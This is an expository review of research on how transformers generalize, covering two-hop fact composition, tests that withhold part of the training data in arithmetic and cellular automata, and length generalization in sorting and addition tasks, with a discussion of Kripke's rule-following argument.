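In several 2026 experiments relevant to reuse, researchers trained models on single facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on questions that combine two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born. Answering such a question takes two lookups, and a model could use the same operation for both. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2-style model on 40,000 artificial facts. Of these, 95% also appeared in two-step training questions, and the rest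 appeared only on their own.

The model learned to answer new questions when both facts had appeared in other two-step questions. Later in training, it also succeeded when only the second-step fact had appeared in them. When the second-step fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model knew the fact.

Swapping predicts this pattern if its definition is extended slightly. The definition covers only inputs of one fixed length, but a single fact can be treated as a question with an empty last place. Then "Barack, wife" and "Malia, mother" are interchangeable, because both give Michelle when nothing follows. If the training set includes the question of when Malia's mother was born, a swap answers the same question about Barack's wife. If Michelle's birth year appeared only as a single fact, there is no two-step question to swap into. The extension also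 fits the late success, because when a first fact never appeared in a two-step question, the only evidence for swapping it is its answer when nothing follows.

Within these limits, the model again seemed to work in two steps. Zhang and colleagues replaced its internal vector for the intermediate person with the vector for the same person from a different fact, and checked whether the final answer stayed correct. It did so more often as training went on, and accuracy on new questions rose in parallel. They attribute the failures to the upper layers never learning to look up single facts, because the lower layers do that and the upper layers only pass the answer on.

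They then made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that the model applied the same layers twice. On the same data, accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was new to two-step questions, and to 84% when both were. A model with a more modern design reached only 54% when both were new. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found similar results with four layers. Models that ran these layers at least twice learned to combine facts that had never been part of a two-step question, while models that ran them once, and ordinary eight-layer models, failed completely. The ability appeared only after the models had mastered new combinations of facts that had been part of two-step questions.

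These experiments count against any coverage account that looks only at the data. Ordinary models failed where looped models succeeded, though both saw the same examples, so no measure computed from the examples alone can predict both results. Widening the permitted swaps so that "Barack, wife" may turn into "Michelle" would bring all the test questions inside the coverage, but it would wrongly predict that ordinary models succeed. The looped models had a single lookup operation that they could apply twice, which the data did not supply.

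An ordinary transformer can also close the gap if the training data changes. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) repeated every fact in a format that begins with a meaningless placeholder, as in "blank, Michelle, born: 1964". This puts the fact where the second step of a two-step question would be. On a fairly small set of facts, accuracy on two-step questions about unfamiliar facts rose from near zero to perfect, although the training data contained no such questions.

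They read this as the transfer of a learned rule to new facts, and tested which parts of the data it depended on:

| Change to the training data | Result on unfamiliar facts |
|---|---|
| Placeholder format for all facts | Complete success |
| No familiar facts in the new format | Failure |
| Only some unfamiliar facts in the new format | Partial success |
| No two-step questions at all | Failure, and on familiar facts too |

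Swapping predicts all four results. The new format turns "blank, Michelle" into a fragment of the same length as "Barack, wife", and the familiar facts provide the contexts that the two fragments share. Without those facts, or without two-step questions, nothing links the fragments. Swapping also can't reach an unfamiliar fact that never appears in the new format. The results therefore don't show that the model learned a rule that goes beyond coverage. The looped models are still better evidence for such a rule.

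A model can answer two-step questions correctly without taking two steps. In earlier work that Venuto and Venuto discuss, Lin and colleagues got correct answers by also training a model to map each intermediate person to itself, and they attributed this success to a direct shortcut from the subject to the answer. When Venuto and Venuto tried a similar method on their harder task without two-step questions, accuracy was zero.

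Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same limit in ordinary language. Their models were 97% accurate on single facts but could not combine facts about people who had never appeared in a compositional context, and none of nine ways of adding training data changed this. They suggest that such exposure is necessary, though the looped models show that not every design needs it.

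Large commercial models now have some of this ability. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, answering without written steps, got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. An example question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Because we don't know what the model was trained on, we cannot tell how much of this ability comes from wider coverage.

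### Different programs that do the same thing

In the tasks so far, the functions stay fixed and the tokens change. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) varied the functions instead. Small transformers received a list of functions and a string of letters, and had to apply the functions in order. Direct models learned to give only the final output, while step-by-step models also wrote the output of each function. The test used orders of functions absent from training.

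The direct models' accuracy depended on the functions. When the functions were common string operations, such as sorting the letters or finding the most frequent one, the models scored between 70% and 100% in some random splits. When the functions were six random letter substitutions, they scored zero, even on sequences of two. Adding a seventh function that did nothing brought them close to perfect accuracy on the substitutions.

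Pruthi and colleagues explain this by composition equivalence. Two sequences of functions are equivalent if they produce the same output for the same input. For example, sorting a string before finding its most frequent letter doesn't change the answer. A function that does nothing creates many equivalences, because it can be moved anywhere in the sequence without affecting the output. A direct model can then succeed on an unseen sequence by treating it as an equivalent sequence it has already learned. It can't rely on this when the functions are random substitutions, because two sequences of those almost never have the same overall effect.

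To test the explanation, they varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Accuracy on sequences of six string operations rose from near zero when no test sequence had an equivalent to roughly 80% when all of them did. Coverage here applies to whole programs, whereas Chang and colleagues define it for fragments of a single task's input.

The main experiment counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of random strings. When the threshold was 95%, direct models reached 84% accuracy even in the split with no shared equivalences. So they can do well on a sequence whose overall function is new, as long as it overlaps with functions from training. A high score in such a split is not evidence that they learned a procedure, because they could be copying the answer of a similar function. The score of zero on random substitutions is easier to interpret,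 because the step-by-step models got nearly everything right in the same splits. A three-layer transformer could therefore learn to apply the functions in a new order, but training on final outputs did not teach it to.

The step-by-step models had limits of their own, which depended on module coverage. This measures how closely the positions and neighbors of each function in training match those in the test. For positions, the measure is

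$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{f}P_{\text{test}}(f\text{ at }j)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{test}}(f\text{ at }j)}{P_{\text{train}}(f\text{ at }j)},$$

where k is now the number of functions in a sequence and j is a position in it. The measure is zero if each function is equally common at each position in both sets, and it grows when the test often puts a function where training rarely did. As it grew, accuracy fell for direct and step-by-step models alike. A model with a fully general procedure would apply "sort" in the same way wherever it came in the sequence. These models had evidently learned something closer to "sort when it comes second", which also helps to explain why they did worse on sequences much longer or shorter than those in training.

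A model can also write out steps but reach its answer by a shortcut. On the string operations, step-by-step models sometimes wrote incorrect intermediate outputs and still gave the right final answer. On the random substitutions, where no shortcut exists, the final answers were right exactly as often as the steps were.

Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the output of short computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that computed the same function as the test programs, but only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the functions' names with random strings didn't change this pattern, so the model wasn't just recognizing the names. Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence between programs accounts for the whole improvement, because real programs differ in many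 ways that the experiment could not control.

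## Tests that withhold part of the training data

Withholding data is more informative when a rule could supply the missing answers, which was not possible in Chang and colleagues' random tables. Researchers identify the training cases a similarity-based learner would need to answer certain new cases. They then train a new model without those training cases. A model that relies on nearby cases should fail on the new cases, while one that learns the rule should do as well as before.

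This reasoning assumes that the researchers removed the cases the learner would have relied on, and that the remaining data is still enough to learn the rule.

### Rules and exemplars

Psychologists call a remembered example an exemplar. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted a design from research on how people learn categories. In their illustration, objects vary in color and shape. Green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", and shape is irrelevant. The learner sees one of three training sets and then has to name a green circle, which none of the sets contains:

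| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond = dax, purple circle = fep | either name | either name |
| Zero shot | green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep, purple circle = fep | dax | either name |

Only partial exposure separates the two learners. Some diamonds are now called daxes and others feps, so a learner looking for the simplest rule can conclude that shape doesn't matter. A learner that compares whole objects finds the green circle equally similar to both, because it shares its color with a dax and its shape with a fep.

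Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on exemplars by subtracting accuracy in the partial-exposure condition from accuracy in the zero-shot condition. A purely rule-based learner scores zero. The cue-conflict condition instead measures which of the two features the learner picks up more easily.

The first test of the score used points in a plane. A linear classifier, which can only separate the points with a straight line, scored zero, and a kernel method scored high. Small neural networks scored in between, and wider ones relied more on exemplars.

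They then trained a small recurrent network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film." When no training review contained the word, the network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly. Accuracy fell to 30% when the training set also included reviews with the word, all of which had the opposite sentiment to the test reviews.

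An experiment with photographs of celebrities had a similar result. A network trained to recognize men correctly identified about 75% of blond men when the training set had no blond people, but only about 60% when it included blond women. The extra photographs were consistent with what the network would have learned without them, so a learner with a simple rule would not have needed to change it. Making the networks deeper or wider did not change their accuracy.

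Reliance on exemplars only partly explains the result for the film reviews. A learner choosing between two equally similar examples should be right 50% of the time, but the network was right only 30% of the time. The word "film" was evidently easier to learn than sentiment, since the network's accuracy under cue conflict was only 20%. The photographs are better evidence of reliance on exemplars, because the gap between conditions remained even for pairs of features that were equally easy to learn.

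The design also treats a rule as a decision that uses few features, which is close to Pothos's definition. But "green diamonds are dax and everything else is fep" is also a rule, and it fits all three examples in the partial-exposure condition. A learner that applied it would call the green circle a fep, and the test would count that answer as exemplar-based. The score therefore measures a preference for simple rules rather than the use of rules in general.

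Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the partial-exposure test to transformers in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, and found that the result depended on how they presented the examples. When a small transformer learned artificial examples during training, it classified the withheld combination entirely by the relevant feature. When the examples instead appeared in the input just before the question, it chose each of the two competing labels about equally often, as an exemplar-based learner should. The second result fits the way attention works, since attention compares parts of the current input.

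Chan and colleagues removed the preference for exemplars in the input by training a transformer on sequences that required the simple rule. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text, was also partly rule-based when it learned from examples in its input, while one with a billion parameters was almost purely exemplar-based. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many simple rules and that only larger models pick up this structure.

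### A missing square of sums

Hu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on addition in 2024. They removed the 441 sums, out of 10,000, in which both numbers were between 40 and 60, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest. The training sum nearest to 50+50 was then 11 steps away. The training set was still much larger than the random 70% of sums that had been enough for perfect accuracy, but the model failed on sums near the middle of the removed range and did well only on those near its edges.

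Holes also appeared in addition that wraps around at 113, addition in base 9, the formula a + 2b + 3, and word problems about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits. The holes remained after moving the square and after repeating some training sums so that every number appeared equally often. But when the square was only 10 wide, GPT-2 got every sum in it right.

Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers rely on nearby cases. But by their own criterion, a rule-based learner needs to see a small set of unit rules in its training data. They checked that every number in the test appeared somewhere in training, but the withheld square also removed some of these unit rules. It contains every addition problem whose tens digits are 4 and 4, 4 and 5, or 5 and 5. A learner that adds column by column would have no examples of these pairs in the tens column, so it could fail the test even though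 it follows a rule.

GPT-2 did well near the edge of the hole in the training data, where sums such as 41+42 still need the missing pair 4 and 4. Missing unit rules can't explain why sums near the edge were easier than those in the middle, so for models that answer directly, this pattern is good evidence that they rely on nearby sums.

The pattern changed when Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out each step. The model now got a sum right if training had included every step and failed otherwise. It got 42+43 right but not 47+48, which requires 4+4+1 in the tens column. That step appears nowhere in the training data because the units column never receives a carry. The holes became triangles bounded by the lines where carrying begins.

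Hu and colleagues still call this case-based because the model only repeats steps from its training data. That seems stricter than their own definition requires. The steps are few, and an ordinary random split easily covers them. The model did fail to infer that 4+4+1 must be one more than 4+4, but that inference requires understanding the number line as well as a procedure for adding columns.

They also repeated the test in the setting where networks grok modular addition, using a modulus of 59 and withholding a square containing 8% of the problems. All five networks got some problems in the square wrong, although the same design reaches 100% accuracy after training on a random 80% of the problems.

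The meaning of "nearby" is less clear here, because the input doesn't mark 29 as closer to 30 than to 3. If we doubled every number, with wraparound, the withheld square would become a scattered set of problems, but the task would be the same for the network, so it should fail on that set too. The square removes every pairing of 17 first numbers with 17 second numbers. The failure shows that the network depends on which pairings are in its training data, but not that it looks up neighbors on the number line.

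### Needing cases to find a rule

A learner may need certain cases to discover a rule that it would then apply everywhere. Without them it would fail because it never found the rule, not because it consults those cases when it answers. In discussing the grokking experiment, Hu and colleagues say that even the ability to learn a systematic algorithm may depend on seeing similar cases. That is true, but it concerns how a network acquires a procedure, and their test was meant to show how a trained model reasons.

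Even a program designed to add by the school method can fail completely, depending on which training sums are withheld. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) tested a simple program that collects single-digit addition rules from the training sums and uses them to reconstruct answers. It got every test sum right when a random 20% of two-digit sums were withheld, but none when certain pairs of units digits were withheld instead. Its score on the second test rose to 85% once it could also use the fact that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

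Networks also depend on data in ways that have little to do with neighbors. *Exploring Grokking* (2024) reports that transformers learning addition with a wraparound at 97 began to generalize only when they trained on about 40% of the problems. The mix of training examples can matter even when they cover almost none of the possible problems. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) describes transformers that add 16 numbers with a wraparound at 257. With standard training, 1.3% of their answers were within about 1 of the correct total. Changing the mix of training examples and the loss raised this to 99.8% with the same number of examples. Those examples made up about 3 in 10³¹ of the possible problems, so hardly any test problem can have had a close neighbor in training.

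That experiment changed two things at once, so the mix of examples may not be the only cause of the result. But *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) similarly finds that, unless training favors easier problems, models cannot fit even the training data in a practical amount of time. According to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), transformers whose training included simple problems learned an efficient procedure for following chains of links and also applied it to more complex chains. In each case, the easy examples seem to help the model find a procedure that it then uses on problems unlike those examples.

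Removing data can even help, as it did when Tomàs and colleagues took a random problem out of the Recursive Feature Machine's training set. Withholding a structured set of problems does not always prevent generalization either. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan proved that, with such a split, a wide enough network with specially constructed starting parameters can go from 0 to 100% accuracy on the withheld problems.

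A model can also fail because it has learned a different rule. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 transformers trained to turn English statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front works for "The dog will sleep". The correct rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which gives a different result for sentences like "The dog that can bark will sleep". Both rules fit the training data, and all the models were accurate on new sentences of the familiar kind. On sentences where the rules give different results, the models fell into two clusters, one for each rule. The models that moved the first auxiliary scored badly, but the pattern of their errors showed that they were applying a rule consistently, which the accuracy score alone would not have shown.

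A further test could keep the square withheld but supply the missing steps in other problems, to show whether the model needs nearby sums or only the steps themselves. For example, three-digit sums such as 147+248 contain 4+4+1 in the tens column. If adding such sums to the training data let the model solve the withheld ones, it had lacked the rule for a step. If it still failed, either it depends on nearby sums or it cannot apply a step learned in one kind of problem to another.

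### Larger and later models

The holes shrink or disappear in some larger pretrained models. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on addition in base 9 and found no obvious hole. When they trained the same architecture from scratch, it got only 30% of the withheld sums right, compared with 92% under a random split.

They don't take this as proof that the pretrained model had learned a rule, since it may have seen base-9 sums before. To reduce that risk, they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1+8=10 became B+I=BA. The model again failed on the withheld sums. If it could learn the rule from any set of symbols, it should have succeeded with letters too. But this failure doesn't show that the model relied on nearby cases when it worked with digits. It may have had a procedure for digits that it couldn't apply to letters.

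Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 using numbers from 0 to 699 and withheld a square 300 wide, which contained 18.5% of all the sums. The model did better still, answering 97.5% of the withheld sums correctly, compared with almost 100% under a random split. The remaining errors clustered in one area, which Hu and colleagues cite as evidence of case-based reasoning. They suggest that stronger models can draw on cases further away.

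That explanation makes the test much less informative. The center of this square is about 150 steps from the nearest training sum. If a case that far away can count as nearby, then neither success nor failure in the square counts against the coverage account. The errors suggest that the model's procedure is imperfect or that the model relies partly on familiar cases, but the 97.5% is much harder to explain by closeness on the number grid.

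The hole still appears in a more recent model. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, on modular addition and on the formula a + 2b + 3. Its accuracy in the withheld square was close to zero. They found no obvious hole on either task with a model of the same size whose attention mechanism includes sine and cosine functions.

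Dong and colleagues see this as a stronger tendency to learn rules. Another explanation is that repeating functions suit these tasks particularly well, since modular addition repeats by definition and the last digit of any count repeats every ten. Either way, as with the looped models, a measure of coverage based only on the training examples can't predict both results. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because OLMo-1B was pretrained on twice as much text.

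All of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026. The test requires control over a model's training data, and outside researchers don't have that control for the strongest commercial models. Fine-tuning such a model on sums with a missing square would reveal little if the model had already learned to add.

Passing such a test can also be ambiguous. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025), transformers could produce certain complete chains when the training data contained only pieces of them. Those pieces included the chains' links, so a coverage account that allows a model to join fragments also predicts success. Ruling out similarity as an explanation requires a task in which similar cases would lead to the wrong answer.

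### A rule entry that training never reveals

Gray built such a task from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update together at each step. In the main experiment, a cell's next value is the XOR of its current value and those of its left and right neighbors, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 and 0 otherwise. Three bits have eight possible patterns, so the rule is a table with eight entries.

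Gray withheld one entry by ignoring the network's predictions wherever the chosen pattern occurred, at every step, so the network was never trained directly on what follows that pattern. But the cell's new value affects three cells in the following row, and the network was trained on many of those. A wrong value for the missing entry would cause visible errors one step later. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps determine the missing values completely, while a single step leaves them undetermined.

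Similarity is misleading here because flipping any one bit changes the answer. Suppose the missing pattern is 101, which contains two 1s and so gives 0. The other seven patterns are:

| Bits that differ from 101 | Patterns | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001, 111, 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 011, 000, 110 | 0 |
| 3 | 010 | 1 |

The three nearest patterns all have the wrong answer, so nearest-neighbor prediction fails. Gray proves that giving every pattern a vote doesn't help, as long as closer patterns never count for less than more distant ones. Write the two possible answers as +1 and −1, and let y(p) be the correct answer for the missing pattern p. Let w(d) be the weight of a pattern that differs from p in d bits, where w(1) ≥ w(2) ≥ w(3) ≥ 0. Patterns that differ in one or three bits vote for −y(p), and those that differ in two vote for y(p). The total vote is therefore

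$$S(p)=y(p)\,\bigl[-3w(1)+3w(2)-w(3)\bigr].$$

Since w(2) is at most w(1), the first two terms sum to zero or less. The last term, −w(3), is also zero or less, so the bracket is never positive and the vote gives either the wrong answer or a tie. By symmetry, the same is true whichever pattern is missing.

For some common kernels the result holds for any number of bits n. If the weight shrinks by a constant factor r with each differing bit, where r is between 0 and 1, the bracket adds up to

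$$(1-r)^n-1,$$

which is always negative. Gray has similar proofs for Gaussian processes, which are a more elaborate kernel method, and for decision trees. The theorem doesn't cover measures that give more weight to patterns two bits away than to those one bit away. One could choose such a measure to get the right answer, but only by building the rule into it, as in the mimicry argument.

A two-layer transformer sometimes found the missing entry anyway. Gray counted a run as successful if the network was right at least 70% of the time where the withheld pattern occurred, and the best networks were right every time. With 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs succeeded, all of them on two of the eight patterns. Gray then gave the other six patterns 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All ten runs succeeded for four of these patterns, but only three succeeded for the fifth and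 four for the sixth.

Success depended on whether the later errors could correct the earlier guess. Gray had the network predict four steps in a row, using its own predictions as the input for the next step. If it passed on probabilities, such as 0.7, then gradient descent could trace an error in a later row back to the guess that caused it. Gray compared this method with two others on a more complicated rule in which each cell depends on five cells, withholding 8 of its 32 entries:

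| Training method | Average accuracy on withheld entries | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on probabilities | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Round to 0 or 1 first | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Predict one step only | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

Always guessing the most common withheld answer would score 62.5%, so the networks that predicted one step learned essentially nothing about the missing entries. However, networks can succeed without passing on probabilities. On another three-bit rule, networks that rounded their predictions succeeded in 10 of 60 runs on patterns where the three nearest neighbors give the wrong answer.

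These results fit the idea that a learner needs evidence to find a rule but doesn't need similar cases with the right answer. Gray's description of the function as "entirely absent" from the training data needs qualifying, because training revealed seven of the eight entries directly and the later rows contained enough information to work out the eighth. A defender of the coverage account could say that the data covered the missing entry indirectly, but coverage then means that the data logically determine the answer, which a rule learner also requires. Ordinary similarity-based methods could not use this evidence. Gray gave a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the starting rows and the visible cells from all four steps. It got every visible cell right but less than 1% of the withheld ones.

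### Can similarity succeed in the learned space?

The main objection is that the transformer may still interpolate, but in the space it has learned, where similarity works well. Gray took six networks that had found the missing entry and trained simple classifiers on their internal vectors, again without the answers for the withheld pattern. Random forests given a single cell's final vector got 94 to 100% of the withheld cases right.

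The other classifiers were much less reliable. On the same vectors, the accuracy of nearest-neighbor prediction and Gaussian processes ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the network. So the vectors contained the answer, but it didn't always determine which vectors were closest together. The objection is stronger for some of these networks than for others.

Gray again replies that the network had to construct this space. The classifiers scored zero even on the vectors that represent the three cells before the first layer. Gray shows that training can't fix this before the first layer because, for cells at a fixed position in the row, flipping any bit moves the combined vector by the same distance, whatever values the network has learned for 0 and 1. The eight patterns keep the same arrangement as before, so the proof still applies. The arrangement can change only when later layers combine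 information from different cells.

The reply is convincing about which step produces the generalization. In Guo and colleagues' circle experiment, a network learned to treat points as similar by training on their labels. Gray's network never received a label for the withheld pattern, so it could not have learned to group that pattern with others just from a shared label, and had to use the pattern's effects on later rows.

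The experiment rules out the explanation that these successes came from comparing the given inputs by how many bits they share. It also rules out the general claim that transformers can only interpolate in this sense. The reply does not refute the weaker claim that the last step is interpolation. Gray says the experiment doesn't show whether, or how often, large language models go beyond interpolation in practice.

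A second benchmark tests whether the ability is limited to cellular automata. The network receives whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must identify two hidden operations that link them, such as XOR followed by OR, then apply them to a new number. The seven possible operations form 49 ordered pairs. Gray withheld one pair at a time and trained on the other 48. Averaged over all 49 tests, the transformer got 41.8% of the withheld cases right, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity-based method. When it had to name the operations without writing out the intermediate results, its accuracy fell by about half or more on three of the four pairs that Gray examined closely.

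This is weaker evidence than the XOR task because there is no proof that similarity must fail, and the training data still include each operation in both positions, so a coverage account that allows a model to recombine familiar parts would predict some success. The transformer also performed much worse than a general procedure. Gray wrote a program that estimates each operation's table from the training examples and then tries every pair. On the seven pairs for which Gray gives the program's scores, it was at least 99% accurate, while the transformer's accuracy ranged from about 12% to 73%.

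## Tests that extend a task beyond its trained size

The withholding tests mostly held out problems of the same size as those in training. Another kind of test uses larger problems. For example, a model trained on 16-digit sums might have to solve 32-digit ones. Researchers propose this kind of test more often than any other for checking whether a model has learned an algorithm.

A table can match any algorithm on a finite set of inputs. A table of 10,000 entries gives the same answers as the addition method taught in school for every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. For numbers of up to 16 digits, the table would need 10³² entries, while the instructions for the school method stay the same length. No finite table covers sums of every size, so a system that can add numbers of any length must be doing something other than looking up whole problems. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic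 Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, note that the grokking experiments don't test whether a network can extend a task to larger sizes, because each experiment uses problems of a single size.

A transformer can in principle pass such a test, because the same parameters can process a text of any length. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to count from one number to another. A simple procedure is to read the two endpoints, look at the last number written, stop if it is the upper endpoint and otherwise write the next number. These steps are the same for a sequence of any length. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, the model counted through sequences of 100 almost perfectly.

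### What has to grow

A task can grow in length, nesting depth, number of steps or number of variables while its rule stays the same. Larger magnitudes and new vocabulary are different because they can introduce tokens the model never saw in training. In the counting task, each number was a single token, and the training sequences started and ended anywhere between 0 and 155, so the longer test sequences contained only familiar tokens. Counting from 200 would have required untrained tokens, and failure would have revealed little about whether the model could count. When a model reads numbers digit by digit, larger numbers are also longer, so growth in magnitude is easy to confuse with growth in length. Theories of length generalization usually assume a fixed vocabulary, though *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension to growing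 vocabularies.

A model can also succeed when a task is extended in one way and fail when it is extended in another. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a short program that checks whether brackets nested at most four deep are balanced. It keeps a running count of opening brackets minus closing ones, and accepts a string if the count always stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. This works for strings of any length, but the program rejects `((((()))))`, which is balanced and only ten symbols long, because it nests five deep.

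Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they trained transformers on addition, with labels showing which digits belonged together. Models that wrote the answer from left to right could add longer numbers than they had trained on, as long as the carries were short. They failed when a carry had to pass through more digits than in training. In 381+619, for example, a carry passes through every digit. Random sums rarely contain long carries, so a test on random sums would not have revealed this failure.

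### Why no finite test is conclusive

Suppose a model passes at every size the experimenters try. The philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein contains a famous argument about what such a record leaves open, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68+57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus":

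$$x \text{ quus } y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

All the person's past answers fit both functions, and under the second the right answer is 5. Kripke calls the suggestion wild, but asks what fact about the person makes it false. Saying that the person learned a general rule doesn't help, because the skeptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way. Saying how the person would answer new questions doesn't help either, because some numbers are too large for anyone to have any tendency to add them, and the skeptic can move the cutoff up to those.

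Kripke asks what makes it the case that a person means one thing rather than another, and his skeptic grants complete knowledge of the person's mind and behavior. People who test networks have a more ordinary problem, because they have seen only some of the answers. But Kripke's example of a rule that matches addition only up to some limit applies to them too. If the longest numbers in a test have 100 digits, a network that correctly adds numbers of up to 100 digits and outputs 5 for anything longer will pass. A longer test would rule out that network, but not one with a higher cutoff.

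Every real network runs out of memory or numerical precision if the numbers are long enough, so none can add numbers of every length. If we say that a network has learned addition, we must mean something weaker, such as that it uses one procedure for as long as its resources allow.

A finite test can still rule out particular alternatives to the general rule. Success on 32-digit sums rules out a memorized table of 16-digit sums and any shortcut that would fail between those lengths. It doesn't rule out a network that starts answering 5 at 101 digits. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a network, but that is a judgment about how networks learn, not a result of the test. Other, less exotic alternatives match the general rule on almost everything in training and depart from it later for an understandable reason.

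### Two ways to sort 16 numbers

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, October 2026) reports such a case. The researchers trained small transformers to write 16 different whole numbers, usually between 1 and 256, in increasing order. Each transformer had two layers, with one attention operation (called a head) in each, and no encoding of token positions. New lists were generated throughout training, so the models hardly ever saw the same list twice. All the models analyzed learned to sort lists of 16 numbers perfectly.

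They then disabled the second layer's attention (an ablation) and tested the models again. Almost every model either still sorted every list correctly or fell to about zero accuracy. Disabling the first layer's attention made every model fail. Gatmiry and colleagues call the models that can do without the second layer's attention single-stage, and the ones that need it two-stage.

The models were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting parameters. On longer lists of up to 256 numbers, the two-stage models were almost perfect and the single-stage models failed.

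To find the next number, a single-stage model attends most strongly to the correct number but also to somewhat larger numbers nearby. The later parts of the network seem to pick the answer from these candidates. This works when the numbers are well spread out but fails on a run of consecutive integers, even one no longer than the training lists.

Longer lists are more crowded. If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbors in the sorted list is

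$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}.$$

With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers, 4 for a list of 64, and exactly 1 for a list of 256, which has to contain every number. In a list of K numbers, the chance that a given gap is 1 is K/N, so a typical training list of 16 has about one such gap. Single gaps of 1 were therefore common in training, but long runs of them almost never occurred.

In the two-stage models, the two attention layers have different roles. With the second layer disabled, most of these models still predicted the next number correctly when the gap was 1, and needed the second layer only for wider gaps. The first layer also seems to give the second a rough upper limit on the next number, which narrows the search. At the training length, the first layer's attention gave noticeable weight to about 1.5 tokens in two-stage models and 3.6 in single-stage ones. On lists eight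 times as long, the figures were 3.1 and 8.7.

The experimenters could also choose which kind of model they got by changing the size of the starting parameters. In one set of runs with numbers up to 128, 26% of the models were two-stage when both layers started with parameters of the same typical size. Making the second layer's starting parameters 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger reduced it to zero. As with the looped models, coverage computed from the training data alone can't predict which models will succeed. But the single-stage models fail on crowded stretches that their training lists rarely contained, which the coverage account explains quite well.

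The two-stage models didn't learn to sort every list either. Gatmiry and colleagues tested lists with one wide gap between neighboring numbers, and every model failed once the gap was wide enough. Models trained on longer lists, where wide gaps are rare, failed at smaller gaps. A model can therefore sort 256 numbers perfectly but make a mistake on a short list with a wide gap. Testing longer lists can't reveal this weakness, because their numbers are closer together.

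The result reversed when the task was to find the smallest number in a list. Here the numbers went up to 4,096 and could repeat. Single-stage models did better on long lists, and two-stage models did worse when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is also more common in long lists. Two-stage models coped better with some lists that contained repeated numbers. Repeats are hard because many copies of the second-smallest number can outweigh a single copy of the smallest. If the smallest has attention score a₁ and each of n copies of its rival has score a₂, the smallest gets more total weight only if

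$$e^{a_1}>n\,e^{a_2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad a_1-a_2>\log n.$$

A third task repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits into the remaining sum. Models that relied more on the second layer tended to do better on larger sets of coins, but the two groups were less distinct.

So a model that uses a second stage has not necessarily learned a more general procedure. Giving each layer two heads also removed the original failure, and all the two-head models in that comparison sorted longer lists with a single stage. In each case, the result on longer lists depended on whether the inputs a model handled badly became more common with length.

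### When transformers should succeed

Zhou and colleagues proposed a general theory, the RASP-Generalization Conjecture. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do, and RASP-L is a simpler version that is meant to include only what transformers can easily learn. It has no loops. Programs in it can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but cannot do other arithmetic with positions. According to the conjecture, a transformer is likely to succeed on longer inputs if three conditions hold:

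1. A single transformer could solve the task at every length.
2. A simple RASP-L program describes the solution.
3. The training data is diverse enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other data.

The third condition is a kind of coverage. The training data must contain cases on which the wrong programs give incorrect outputs, but those cases don't need to be near the test cases.

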